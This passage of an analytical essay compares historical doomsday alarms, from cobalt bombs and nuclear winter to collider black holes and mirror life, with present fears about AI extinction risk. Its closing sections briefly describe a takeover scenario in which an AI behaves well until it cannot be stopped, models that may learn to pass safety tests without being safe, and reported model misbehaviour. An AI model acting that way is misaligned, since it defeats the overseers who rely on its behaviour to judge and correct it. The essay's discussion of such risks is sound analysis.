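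Szilard worried that a country about to lose a war might threaten to do this, and that no enemy would dare to treat the threat as a bluff. He was not predicting that anyone would carry it out. David Lilienthal, who had just retired as head of the Atomic Energy Commission, attacked the four scientists as part of a "new cult of doom". Szilard replied that Lilienthal had called the statements frightening but not untrue, and that he was against keeping a house fire secret from the occupants.

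Other physicists disputed the science. In Time's *Hydrogen Hysteria*, some said that winds blow in all directions, that nobody knew how much prolonged radiation it took to kill a person, and that killing everyone would take an improbably large quantity of material. James Arnold of the University of Chicago thought that a bomb able to kill nearly everyone might be built in five or ten years for $4 billion to $40 billion, but he doubted that it would kill the last human being. One newspaper printed his doubts under the headline *Hydrogen Bomb Could End All Life on Earth, Report*. In New Zealand, *Power of New Bomb* opened with the claim that a single hydrogen bomb could kill everyone in the world.

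Nobody has built a cobalt bomb of this kind, so the warning remains untested. Landau-Taylor says the weather would spread the dust so unevenly that covering the globe is effectively impossible, which makes Arnold's version more believable than Szilard's. Ordinary hydrogen bombs caused a similar fear that continued after the broadcast. In 1955 Albert Einstein, Bertrand Russell and others signed a manifesto stating that a war fought with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". This wording, quoted at more length in *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023), is much more careful than the headlines.

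### Famine and the limits to growth

*The Population Bomb* (1968), by the biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich, is the clearest failure. They predicted that population would outrun food and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines killed many people in that decade, in Bangladesh for example, but far fewer than that. The world had about 3.5 billion people when the book came out and has more than 8 billion now, largely because new varieties of wheat and rice, and more fertiliser, raised harvests. Even if the new crops averted the predicted famines, the Ehrlichs were still wrong, because they had written that no crash programme could prevent them.

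*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is harder to judge, although people often mention the two books together. The Club of Rome, a group of scientists, economists and officials, published it to report the results of a computer model linking population, industry, food, resources and pollution. As Beard and Bronson quote it, the book concluded that if growth trends continued unchanged, the planet would reach its limits "sometime within the next one hundred years". The deadline is therefore 2072, and the forecast no longer applies if the trends change. Landau-Taylor treats it as a failed prophecy because food, metals and fuels are more abundant today than in 1972. That is good evidence against anyone who expected shortages by now, but it doesn't refute a conditional forecast that still has decades to run.

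His evidence on pollution suggests that people averted a harm, which is not the conclusion he draws. He writes that engineers developed scrubbers, incinerators and lined landfills, and that most wealthy countries made such improvements compulsory during the 1970s. The book deserves little of the credit, because Congress had already passed the American Clean Air Act in 1970, the year 20 million Americans marched on the first Earth Day, but earlier alarms about pollution may deserve a lot. The book was also too optimistic on one point, expressing the hope that nuclear power would stop carbon dioxide from building up before it measurably affected the climate.

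### Nuclear winter

By the early 1980s some scientists had begun to worry more about smoke than about radiation. They reasoned that soot from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes it out, and block sunlight for years. Harvests would fail even in countries that had not been bombed. Five of these scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published a model of this in the journal *Science* in 1983. Sagan had already told readers of a Sunday magazine that there was "a real possibility of the extinction of the human species". Beard and Bronson say that even at the time other scientists thought the modelling primitive, and that going to the public first was more controversial still.

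Landau-Taylor considers the theory of nuclear winter largely discredited. He points out that activist scientists, again including Paul Ehrlich as an organiser, promoted it to frighten governments. He also cites two natural tests that went against it. Smoke from the burning oil wells of the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as predicted, and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared faster than the models implied. The oil fires embarrassed Sagan, who had expected them to cool the region, but they are a limited test of the theory because a burning oil well is a much smaller fire than a burning city.

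The Canadian fires are also weaker evidence against the theory than he suggests. Yu, Toon and colleagues (2019), in *Black Carbon Lofts Wildfire Smoke High into the Stratosphere*, tracked the smoke by satellite. It disappeared about 40 per cent faster than a standard model predicted, but satellites could still detect it more than eight months after the fires. It also climbed from 12 to 23 kilometres within two months because the sun heated its soot, and this self-lofting is a central part of the theory.

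Recent models disagree mainly about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2018), in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would get there to cause a nuclear winter. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global Food Insecurity and Famine*, assumed much larger amounts and estimated that such a war could starve more than two billion people, and a war between the United States and Russia more than five billion. In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a committee of the US National Academies reviewed each step from the choice of targets to the effects on society. It took the possibility of severe global effects seriously, stressed how uncertain several steps remain, and called for more research, including systematic comparisons between models.

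"Largely discredited" is therefore too strong, and whether the warning was correct remains unsettled. Sagan's talk of extinction has less support than the rest, since even the estimated five billion deaths would leave more than a billion people alive. It is also impossible to say whether the alarm helped to prevent the war it described. Beard and Bronson credit it with some influence on arms control, and report that Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan that Sagan had such an influence, but many other things were also pushing the two governments towards arms control.

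### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and free chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone. Ozone blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer would mean more skin cancer and damage to crops. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which led to the phasing out of CFCs.

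The ozone layer is a clear case of a sound warning that people acted on. Unlike with the millennium bug, some of the harm came before the remedy, so scientists could confirm the danger by measuring the ozone hole and the chlorine in it. Newman, Oman and colleagues (2009), in *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer If Chlorofluorocarbons Had Not Been Regulated?*, simulated continued growth in production and found that two thirds of the ozone would have been gone by 2065. Few scientists claimed that ozone loss would kill everyone, though the writer in the 1980 feminist bulletin did.

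Landau-Taylor gives half a sentence to the replacement of CFCs, as one of several examples of industry solving a pollution problem. He is right that the problem was solved. But someone who counted only the apocalypses that failed to arrive would have to count the ozone scare as another false alarm, and a careless reader of his chronology could wrongly conclude the same.

### Machine takeover

Fear of machines that escape control is much older than the present AI industry. Samuel Butler wrote in 1863 about machines that improve themselves and displace humanity, and Beard and Bronson believe he was the first to raise the idea. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), robots exterminate the human race. When it opened in Tokyo, it disturbed a biology professor, Makoto Nishimura, so much that he set out to build benevolent robots. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, said in a 1951 talk that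 thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1949 that machines would do what people asked and not what they ought to have asked, and ten years later that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. Arthur Samuel of IBM replied that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that someone has not put in. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new*, a reprint from the same Pessimists Archive that Ng recommended, concludes that Wiener's prophecies, like Butler's, did not come true. However, Wiener's warning about dominance was about machines far more capable than any that existed in 1960 and had no date on it, so it remains open and its age is not evidence against it.

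### Panics about real threats

Harper, who researches the history of these fears, calls a brief, intense period of pessimism about humanity's future an "extinction panic". Rapid changes in science, technology and politics set off these panics, which fade as people get used to the changes. Harper's main example is the 1920s, and the present decade looks similar.

Unlike a technology panic, an extinction panic in Harper's sense can be about a real danger. It is a panic because it rests on the conviction that people are too selfish and violent to save themselves. Harper thinks faulty or misapplied science caused some extinction panics, including the fears of famine in the 1960s and 1970s, but that the nuclear scares of the Cold War were responses to "all-too-real threats". Harper therefore wants governments to take the risks from AI seriously and spend money on them, but does not treat doom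 as settled.

The table gives the verdict on each alarm.

| Alarm | What people feared | By when | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New weapons, 1924 | Mankind would exterminate itself | No date | Partly right |
| Atomic energy, 1925 | Annihilation of humanity | No date | Open |
| Bombers, 1932 | End of European civilisation | The next war | Refuted |
| Cobalt bomb, 1950 | Radioactive dust would kill everyone | No date | Open |
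| Overpopulation, 1968 | Hundreds of millions would starve | 1970s | Refuted |
| Limits to growth, 1972 | Growth would end in collapse | 2072 | Open; pollution partly averted |
| CFCs, 1974 | Loss of ozone, more cancer | Coming decades | Averted |
| Nuclear winter, 1983 | Global famine, perhaps extinction | After a nuclear war | Open |
| Machine takeover, 1863–1960 | Machines would rule or destroy humanity | No date | Open |

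Events have clearly refuted only two of the nine alarms, and neither was a claim that everyone would die. The sample is small and consists of famous cases, so the proportions mean little. Still, premise 2 of the panic argument, that nearly all past alarms proved false or greatly exaggerated, has less support here than it had for radio and comics.

Landau-Taylor answers that the most careful writers avoid dates and speak only of possible scenarios, so nobody can prove them wrong, while the popular versions that did have dates, with famine in the 1970s or flooded cities by 2015, keep failing. This is a fair complaint about anyone who benefits from the vivid version and retreats to the careful one when it fails. It is less fair to Sagan or Szilard, who described what would follow from a particular kind of war or weapon. They were not wrong about the consequences just because the war never happens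 or the weapon is never used.

### A panic argument that the objection misses

At least one critic of AI fears argues from past alarms about large-scale disaster. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. He cites a magazine that announced an age of famine in 1964, writers who thought the Earth could not sustain four billion people, peak oil, and a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions. The objection that past panics were only about morals and nerves does not answer Lewis, because his examples were about mass death and economic collapse.

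An objector has to dispute Lewis's cases instead, and some of them are weak. He compares the pundit's forecast with a Covid-19 death toll of 7 million over three years, but that figure includes only the deaths that governments reported. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, which makes the forecast look much less foolish. Lewis also makes an exception for nuclear weapons, which he calls the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. If he is right, the people who raised the alarm about them in the 1950s were responding to a real danger.

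## Doomsday risks that scientists tried to rule out

Most alarms since 1914 were about what governments might do with a weapon, or what whole populations might do to their food and air. In a few cases, scientists asked whether an experiment they were planning could accidentally destroy the world. These cases are the closest precedents for warnings from the people who build AI. The scientists wrote down much of their reasoning, so we can see why they went ahead.

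### Setting fire to the air

In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb wondered whether its heat could ignite the atmosphere. Atomic nuclei repel one another, but at high enough temperatures they collide so hard that some fuse and release energy. If the bomb made nitrogen nuclei in the nearby air fuse, and the energy released heated the next layer of air enough for fusion to continue there, the reaction could spread around the world.

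In a classified Los Alamos report of August 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. They wrote it a year after the first bomb test, so it may not match the wartime reasoning exactly. A reaction can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy, so they compared the two rates. Most of the energy is lost through electrons, which pick it up from the nuclei and give it off as radiation. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes instead of keeping the region hot.

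Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that each reaction would release a generous 17.7 million electronvolts. They still found that the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature. The margin was narrowest just above 100 billion degrees, where the air would lose about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained. Only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and in so large a volume, escaping radiation would take extra energy from the electrons. But the physicists mentioned a "distant probability" that the air could burn in some more complicated way, and called further work highly desirable.

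In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led one of the bomb project's main laboratories. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* quotes her account, in which Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but calculation put it slightly lower.

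Hans Bethe, who had run the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in 1976 that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". When the physicist Adrian Kent asked him about Compton's figure in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, adds that nobody could derive such a number from the 1946 report. Compton lived for three years after Buck's article and apparently never corrected it, so Kent infers that he did state the figure. In that case, the figure is evidence of how much risk one leader of the project would have accepted, but very weak evidence about whether nitrogen could ignite.

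Later work supported Bethe. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, calculated that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain such a reaction. The oceans would need twenty times their actual amount of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and even then igniting them would take a bomb of 20 million megatons. Weapons designers had also found by then that a large fusion reaction is hard to start on purpose. However, some of this confidence came only with hindsight. Teller told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risks had been greater at the first test, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

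### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues warned that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and persuaded him to hold off. In 1974 Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend certain experiments of this kind. Many biologists disagreed with the moratorium but kept to it.

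The following February, 140 researchers met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. Rogers (2023), who covered the meeting as a journalist, recalls it in *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*. The sessions were contentious because people's careers depended on the outcome, and many attendees feared that Congress would write harsher rules if they wrote none. On the last day, the researchers voted to let most of the work resume under safety guidelines matched to the estimated danger, but they ruled out experiments with highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins. The National Institutes of Health then made the guidelines a condition of its funding.

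Nobody at Asilomar could calculate the risk from genetically modified bacteria, as Konopinski and colleagues had for the risk of igniting the nitrogen in the atmosphere. Berg said in 2007 that the organisers "overestimated the risks" but had no data, and that caution had been sensible. In 2015 he added that the committee members had privately thought the experiments carried little or no risk, although none could say it was zero.

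Regulators relaxed many of the rules over the following decades, and Rogers counts no genetic engineering disasters in fifty years. Since no disaster followed when the rules were loosened, it is more likely that the ordinary experiments were never going to cause one than that the strict rules had prevented it. This is not evidence about experiments that stayed forbidden or under tight containment.

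This was probably never a claim about human extinction. The scientists' letter was about new diseases. Members of the public added larger fears, such as a virus that would kill a single racial group, and the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, warned of "monsters".

### Strangelets

In the late 1990s Brookhaven National Laboratory was preparing to smash gold nuclei together in its new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). A letter in *Scientific American* in July 1999 raised the fear that the machine might create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek started a second scare while trying to calm the first. He mentioned a possible disaster involving objects called strangelets, and journalists took it up even though he had described it as "not plausible". Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review the dangers, and three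 theorists at CERN, the European physics laboratory, wrote a separate assessment.

Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark. Some theorists have suggested that matter containing a third kind, the strange quark, could be more stable. A strangelet is a small lump of this matter. In the Brookhaven review, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues explain how a negatively charged strangelet might grow. It would attract a positively charged nucleus, absorb some of it and become positive, then capture electrons until it was negative again and could attract another nucleus. This could continue until it had converted the whole planet. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would gather a cloud of electrons as an ordinary nucleus does.

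A disaster therefore required strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it to survive long enough, those lumps to be negatively charged, and the collider to make them. The Brookhaven reviewers thought each of these unlikely and considered theory alone enough to rule out any danger, but they also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include iron nuclei, and some of these hit iron in the lunar soil. About 10<sup>28</sup> such collisions have taken place in the Moon's lifetime without turning it into strange matter. RHIC's designers expected about 200 billion gold collisions in ten years.

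Cosmic rays striking the Moon are an imperfect comparison for RHIC's collisions. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so anything it creates flies onwards at great speed and would probably break up in the next collision. RHIC's two beams met head-on, so a strangelet might have emerged almost at rest. How much the Moon's survival proves therefore depends on assumptions about such details. Under the assumptions Jaffe and colleagues found most reasonable, the chance of disaster during RHIC's ten planned years was below 2 in 100 billion. More cautious assumptions gave limits of 2 in a million and 1 in 100,000. When they counted only collisions of gold nuclei at RHIC's full energy and made pessimistic assumptions about speed, the Moon's survival gave no useful limit.

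Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to close the gap by considering cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up in the gas that forms new stars and later make those stars explode. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits how often this can happen. The CERN theorists put the risk from RHIC below 2 in 100 million over ten years and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that this argument also has a gap. A strangelet that lasted for, say, a second would decay in space long before a star formed, but at RHIC it would have time to start growing.

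Kent did not argue that RHIC was dangerous. He objected to the claim that these limits alone were reassuring. The world then held about six billion people, and a 2 in 100 million chance of killing all of them is, on average, 120 deaths:

6,000,000,000 × 0.00000002 = 120

With a world population of six billion, the Brookhaven limit of 1 in 100,000 equals an expected 60,000 deaths. No government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public, so Kent thought it made no sense to call a limit of that size safe. The Brookhaven reviewers wrote in their first draft that even a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the phrase after Kent complained.

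The CERN theorists had also written that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Their limit on the risk was 2 in a billion per year, which adds up to one expected catastrophe over that period, so the limit was compatible with the Earth's probable destruction. The panel's leader, Alvaro De Rújula, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply such a small probability by the world's population. Kent has the stronger argument, since insurers and safety regulators routinely make such calculations.

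But the figure of 120 deaths was an upper limit on the risk from RHIC, not an estimate of it, and Kent accepted that the true risk was exactly zero if current physics is right. He objected to how physicists had reassured the public, and he wanted future reviews to include experts with no stake in the experiment. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) observes that CERN might have gained from a delay at Brookhaven, which makes its finding that RHIC was safe more credible. But CERN was also planning heavy-ion collisions of its own, so it had an interest in finding them safe.

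RHIC started up in 2000 and made its last collisions on 6 February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026). WSHU (2026), a public radio station, puts the total at over 300 trillion collisions. This is about 1,500 times the number in the safety review, though many involved protons or lighter nuclei instead of gold.

### Black holes at CERN

The fear of black holes returned in 2008, as CERN prepared to start the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Some theories in which space has extra dimensions imply that the LHC could make microscopic black holes. Physicists expect any such hole to evaporate almost instantly by giving off radiation, as Stephen Hawking predicted in the 1970s. But nobody had observed a black hole doing this.

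Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, considered what would happen if Hawking was wrong that such black holes evaporate. Cosmic rays would then have been making stable black holes on Earth for billions of years. Most would start with an electric charge, which would slow them down until they stopped inside the planet, so Earth's survival is evidence that they are harmless. It is weaker evidence about black holes that are both stable and neutral, because those made by cosmic rays could pass straight through the Earth, while a slower one from the LHC might stay. Giddings and Mangano thought this combination physically implausible but still examined it.

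In these theories, gravity becomes unusually strong below a certain distance. If that distance is less than about 20 billionths of a metre, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. If it is greater, the hole might consume the Earth sooner. But cosmic rays would also have made such holes in white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to trap them, and the holes would have destroyed those stars long ago. Astronomers can see such stars that are more than a billion years old, which rules out any distance above about 1.5 billionths of a metre. Together, the safe range and the excluded range cover every possible distance, so no dangerous case remains. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". CERN's safety group agreed in its *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008).

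Two private citizens, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, had meanwhile asked a court in Hawaii to stop the LHC. The district court dismissed the case that September in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008). Wagner appealed, but the Ninth Circuit held in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) that he lacked standing, which requires a "credible threat of harm". According to Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010), the judges also found that he had sued the wrong party, because the American government does not control the LHC. They did not have to decide whether Giddings and Mangano's astrophysics was correct.

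### How far to trust a very small number

CERN published no probability for a black-hole disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure of less than 10<sup>-40</sup> at an Oxford conference. That much confidence is hard to justify, because physicists make mistakes far more often than once in 10<sup>40</sup> arguments, and a mistake in the reasoning would make the figure worthless.

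Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this worry into a formula. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. A safety report supplies only P(X|A). What people want to know is P(X), and that also depends on how likely the argument is to be wrong and how dangerous the experiment would be in that case.

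Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The case where the argument is sound adds slightly less than one in a billion to the total risk. The case where it is flawed adds a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

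One flaw in a thousand arguments is a plausible guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Experts also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954 Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that its designers expected to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded fifteen, because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The CERN argument about strangelets has around thirty steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3 per cent chance that it fails somewhere. In 2015 Kent corrected a slip that had doubled one of his own figures.

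The hardest term to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. If the reader in the example had put it at one in a billion, the total would have stayed at one in a billion, however likely a flaw was. A low figure is partly defensible, because a wrong step in the argument about stars would not make negative strangelets exist. Ord and colleagues reply that nobody has good grounds for any particular value, so nobody should assume a tiny one without an argument. They illustrate this by supposing that society would tolerate an average of 1,000 deaths from the LHC and that the safety case has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. P(X|not A) would then have to be under 0.15 per cent. They thought this too bold to assume and asked for more analysis, but they expected CERN to go ahead without it.

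Applied carelessly, the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no known way a pencil could do this, and that not dropping it is just as likely to cause a disaster. Extra arguments for safety also help if they are independent. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for offering several arguments, so that a later one still holds if an earlier one fails. The arguments at Brookhaven were less independent than they looked, because even the limits based on the Moon and stars relied on some theory about strangelets, as Kent pointed out.

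### How much risk is acceptable

Few scientists have said how large a chance of killing everyone would be acceptable. The table lists the limits people have proposed or reportedly used, and the average number of deaths each implies among people alive at the time.

| Source of the limit | Activity | Highest acceptable chance | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compton, according to Buck | Atomic bomb project | 3 in a million | About 7,000 |
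| The "asteroid test" | Colliders | 1 in a billion per year | About 6 per year |
| Kent, counting only people now alive | Colliders | 10<sup>-15</sup> per year | 0.000006 per year |
| Kent, counting future generations | Colliders | 10<sup>-22</sup> per year | Nearly zero |
| Scott Aaronson, computer scientist | AI | Perhaps 2 in 100 | About 160 million |

Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an asteroid test, which accepts an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk that an asteroid will wipe out humanity. Kent rejects this reasoning, arguing that a company that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by saying that many more die naturally.

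Kent bases his own limits on British rules for nuclear waste, which allow at most a one in a million chance per year of an accident that might kill about five people. The world's population is roughly a billion times that number, so he divides the permitted chance by a billion. His stricter limit also counts people not yet born. If ten billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years and each lives for a century, there will be 10<sup>17</sup> of them, ten million times the number alive at once. Kent admits that counting future people is controversial and that limits this strict could stop some worthwhile experiments.

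AI Impacts reports that Aaronson's limit on acceptable doomsday risk "might be as high as" 2 per cent if the reward were answers to humanity's greatest questions. That is several thousand times the risk Compton would reportedly accept in a war against the Nazis. Both men were giving personal views, and nobody had authorised either of them to set the limit for everyone else.

### Mirror life and messages to space

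In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror life. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves, and life on Earth builds its proteins and DNA almost entirely from one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might still find enough to eat, because some nutrients are identical to their mirror images. The scientists feared it could cause fatal infections in people and many other animals and plants.

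Some of the scientists who warned against mirror bacteria had hoped to make mirror cells themselves. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away and asked researchers not to build one unless new evidence showed it to be safe. Whether it would be safe is still an open question in 2026. Researchers can test parts of the argument with mirror molecules, which are not alive and may make useful drugs, but a full test would require building the bacterium. Researchers still disagree about how close to a living cell such work should come.

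A longer-running dispute concerns whether to send powerful radio messages to possible alien civilisations, some of which might be hostile. AI Impacts traces it from about 2005 to a 2015 statement in which 28 scientists and business leaders asked for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent more. The field has never agreed on binding rules, and no calculation could predict how unknown aliens would respond.

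### The comparison with AI

AI resembles these open cases more than it resembles the colliders. AI Impacts notes that researchers have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction from AI. Physicists could compare the energy that burning air would gain and lose, and point to cosmic rays that had already caused similar collisions on the Moon without destroying it. But no established theory predicts what goals a trained system will end up with, and astronomers cannot observe how such systems turned out on an older planet. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that decision-makers must therefore rely on expert judgement, as they often do with other risks, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

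The formula can raise an estimated risk of one in a billion a thousandfold, but it hardly raises an estimate of 10 per cent, and doubts about an argument for danger can lower the estimate. Suppose someone puts the chance of extinction at 30 per cent if the usual argument about misaligned goals is sound, and at 2 per cent if it isn't. If they think the argument is as likely to be wrong as right, their overall estimate is 16 per cent, which is about half the original figure but still thousands of times higher than Compton's limit.

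Burning air and strangelets don't belong among the failed prophecies cited in the argument from past panics, because the scientists who examined these dangers considered disaster very unlikely, checked, and turned out to be right. Their record shows that some experts can assess a risk to the whole world soberly. But it isn't evidence that experts who put such a risk at 10 per cent are usually wrong, because none of the physicists or biologists in the settled cases is known to have given a figure anywhere near that high.

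The lack of a calculation does not show that AI is dangerous. The biologists of 1974 had no calculation either, and the danger they feared turned out to be small. Rogers takes some comfort from that history. He expects AI to prove as unexpectedly complicated as the genome did, and he thinks it would need something like consciousness to threaten humanity, so there would be plenty of time to prepare. But the usual argument for loss of control requires only a very capable system with the wrong goals, conscious or not.

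Experience could still settle whether AI is dangerous, as it did for recombinant DNA, if the dangers first appear in small, correctable forms. A harmful strain of bacteria would probably have made a few laboratory workers ill before it threatened anyone else. But in the "AI 2027" scenario, the system behaves well until people can no longer stop it, so years of good behaviour would not be evidence that it was safe.

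## Which fears about AI the objection covers

Most fears about AI are of harms smaller than extinction, such as chatbots making students lazy, replacing children's friends, spreading false stories and putting adults out of work. People with these fears can't answer the argument from past panics by saying that those panics were only about morals, minds and jobs, because their own fears are about the same things.

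The table matches some present fears with older alarms that resemble them.

| Present fear | Similar older alarm | Harm alleged | Does the objection help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who rely on chatbots will stop thinking | Writing, c. 370 BC | Mental | No |
| Children will get attached to chatbots and neglect their friends | Radio, 1941 | Mental | No |
| Chatbots will spread false stories | Coffee houses, 1675 | Political | No |
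| AI will put huge numbers of people out of work | Weaving machines, 1810s | Economic | No |
| Terrorists will use AI to design a plague | New weapons, 1924 | Civilisational, perhaps extinction | Yes, against lists of social panics |
| AI will escape control and kill everyone | Machine takeover, 1863–1960 | Extinction | Yes, against lists of social panics |

Even for the last two fears, the objection doesn't answer a critic like James Lewis, who cites past alarms about mass death.

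### Familiar fears

A fear can resemble an old alarm and still be correct. Parents who worry about chatbots sound a lot like Mary Preston, the paediatrician who warned about radio in 1941, but a radio serial could not reply to a child as a chatbot can. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI denied responsibility. The lawsuit doesn't prove the allegation, and one case can't show how often such things happen. But a court can check the claim about what the chatbot did, and Preston's mistakes about radio have little bearing on whether that claim is true.

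People who fear for jobs can also dispute the comparison without mentioning extinction. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that earlier machines either made workers more efficient or took over narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic, so workers could move on to more complicated work. AI may compete with people at nearly all mental work, leaving them much less to move on to. If this is right, it explains why earlier warnings about jobs were wrong and why a new one might not be.

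### What the public worries about

Ordinary people seem to worry more about familiar harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, asked 4,800 Americans in June 2024 to rate possible outcomes of AI. Participants thought AI was less capable of causing an existential catastrophe than immediate harms, and that a catastrophe was less likely within ten years. Across the three experiments, people worried most about ethical problems, bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

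Participants also rated how significant each outcome would be if it happened, and existential and immediate risks scored about the same. People probably gave high ratings to anything that sounded bad, or did not picture a catastrophe in which everyone dies, rather than judging the end of humanity to be no worse than a lot of misinformation. The figures are also average ratings from an online panel, so they don't show what share of the public would name extinction or loss of control if asked what worried them about AI. Opinion may also have changed since 2024.

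Still, the American public's widespread worries in 2024 were about misinformation and work, and the ratings show no sign of a public panic about extinction. Much of the alarm about extinction came from specialists. They could be wrong too, but the usual explanation, that newspapers frighten the public about a device few people understand, wouldn't account for their mistake.

### Who makes the larger claims

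The specialists include people who run AI companies, as the 2023 statement on extinction showed. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works for the AI evaluation group METR, reports that a number of researchers and industry leaders now think the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing its development. She links to statements by Paul Christiano, Anthropic head Dario Amodei and others. OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents of model misbehavior. On 30 September, METR's president testified at a Senate subcommittee hearing called "Rogue AI" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

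Cotra takes the danger seriously but calls the science of it "nascent". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model well behaved or only good at the tests.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes two main versions of the claim that AI could cause human extinction. In one, people use AI to make weapons. Researchers have shown that a system designed to find medicines could instead propose thousands of possible chemical weapons, some potentially deadlier than any known. Chemical weapons kill the people near them, so a threat to everyone would more plausibly come from an engineered germ. The AI would be doing what its user wanted, so this would not be a loss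 of control in the usual sense.

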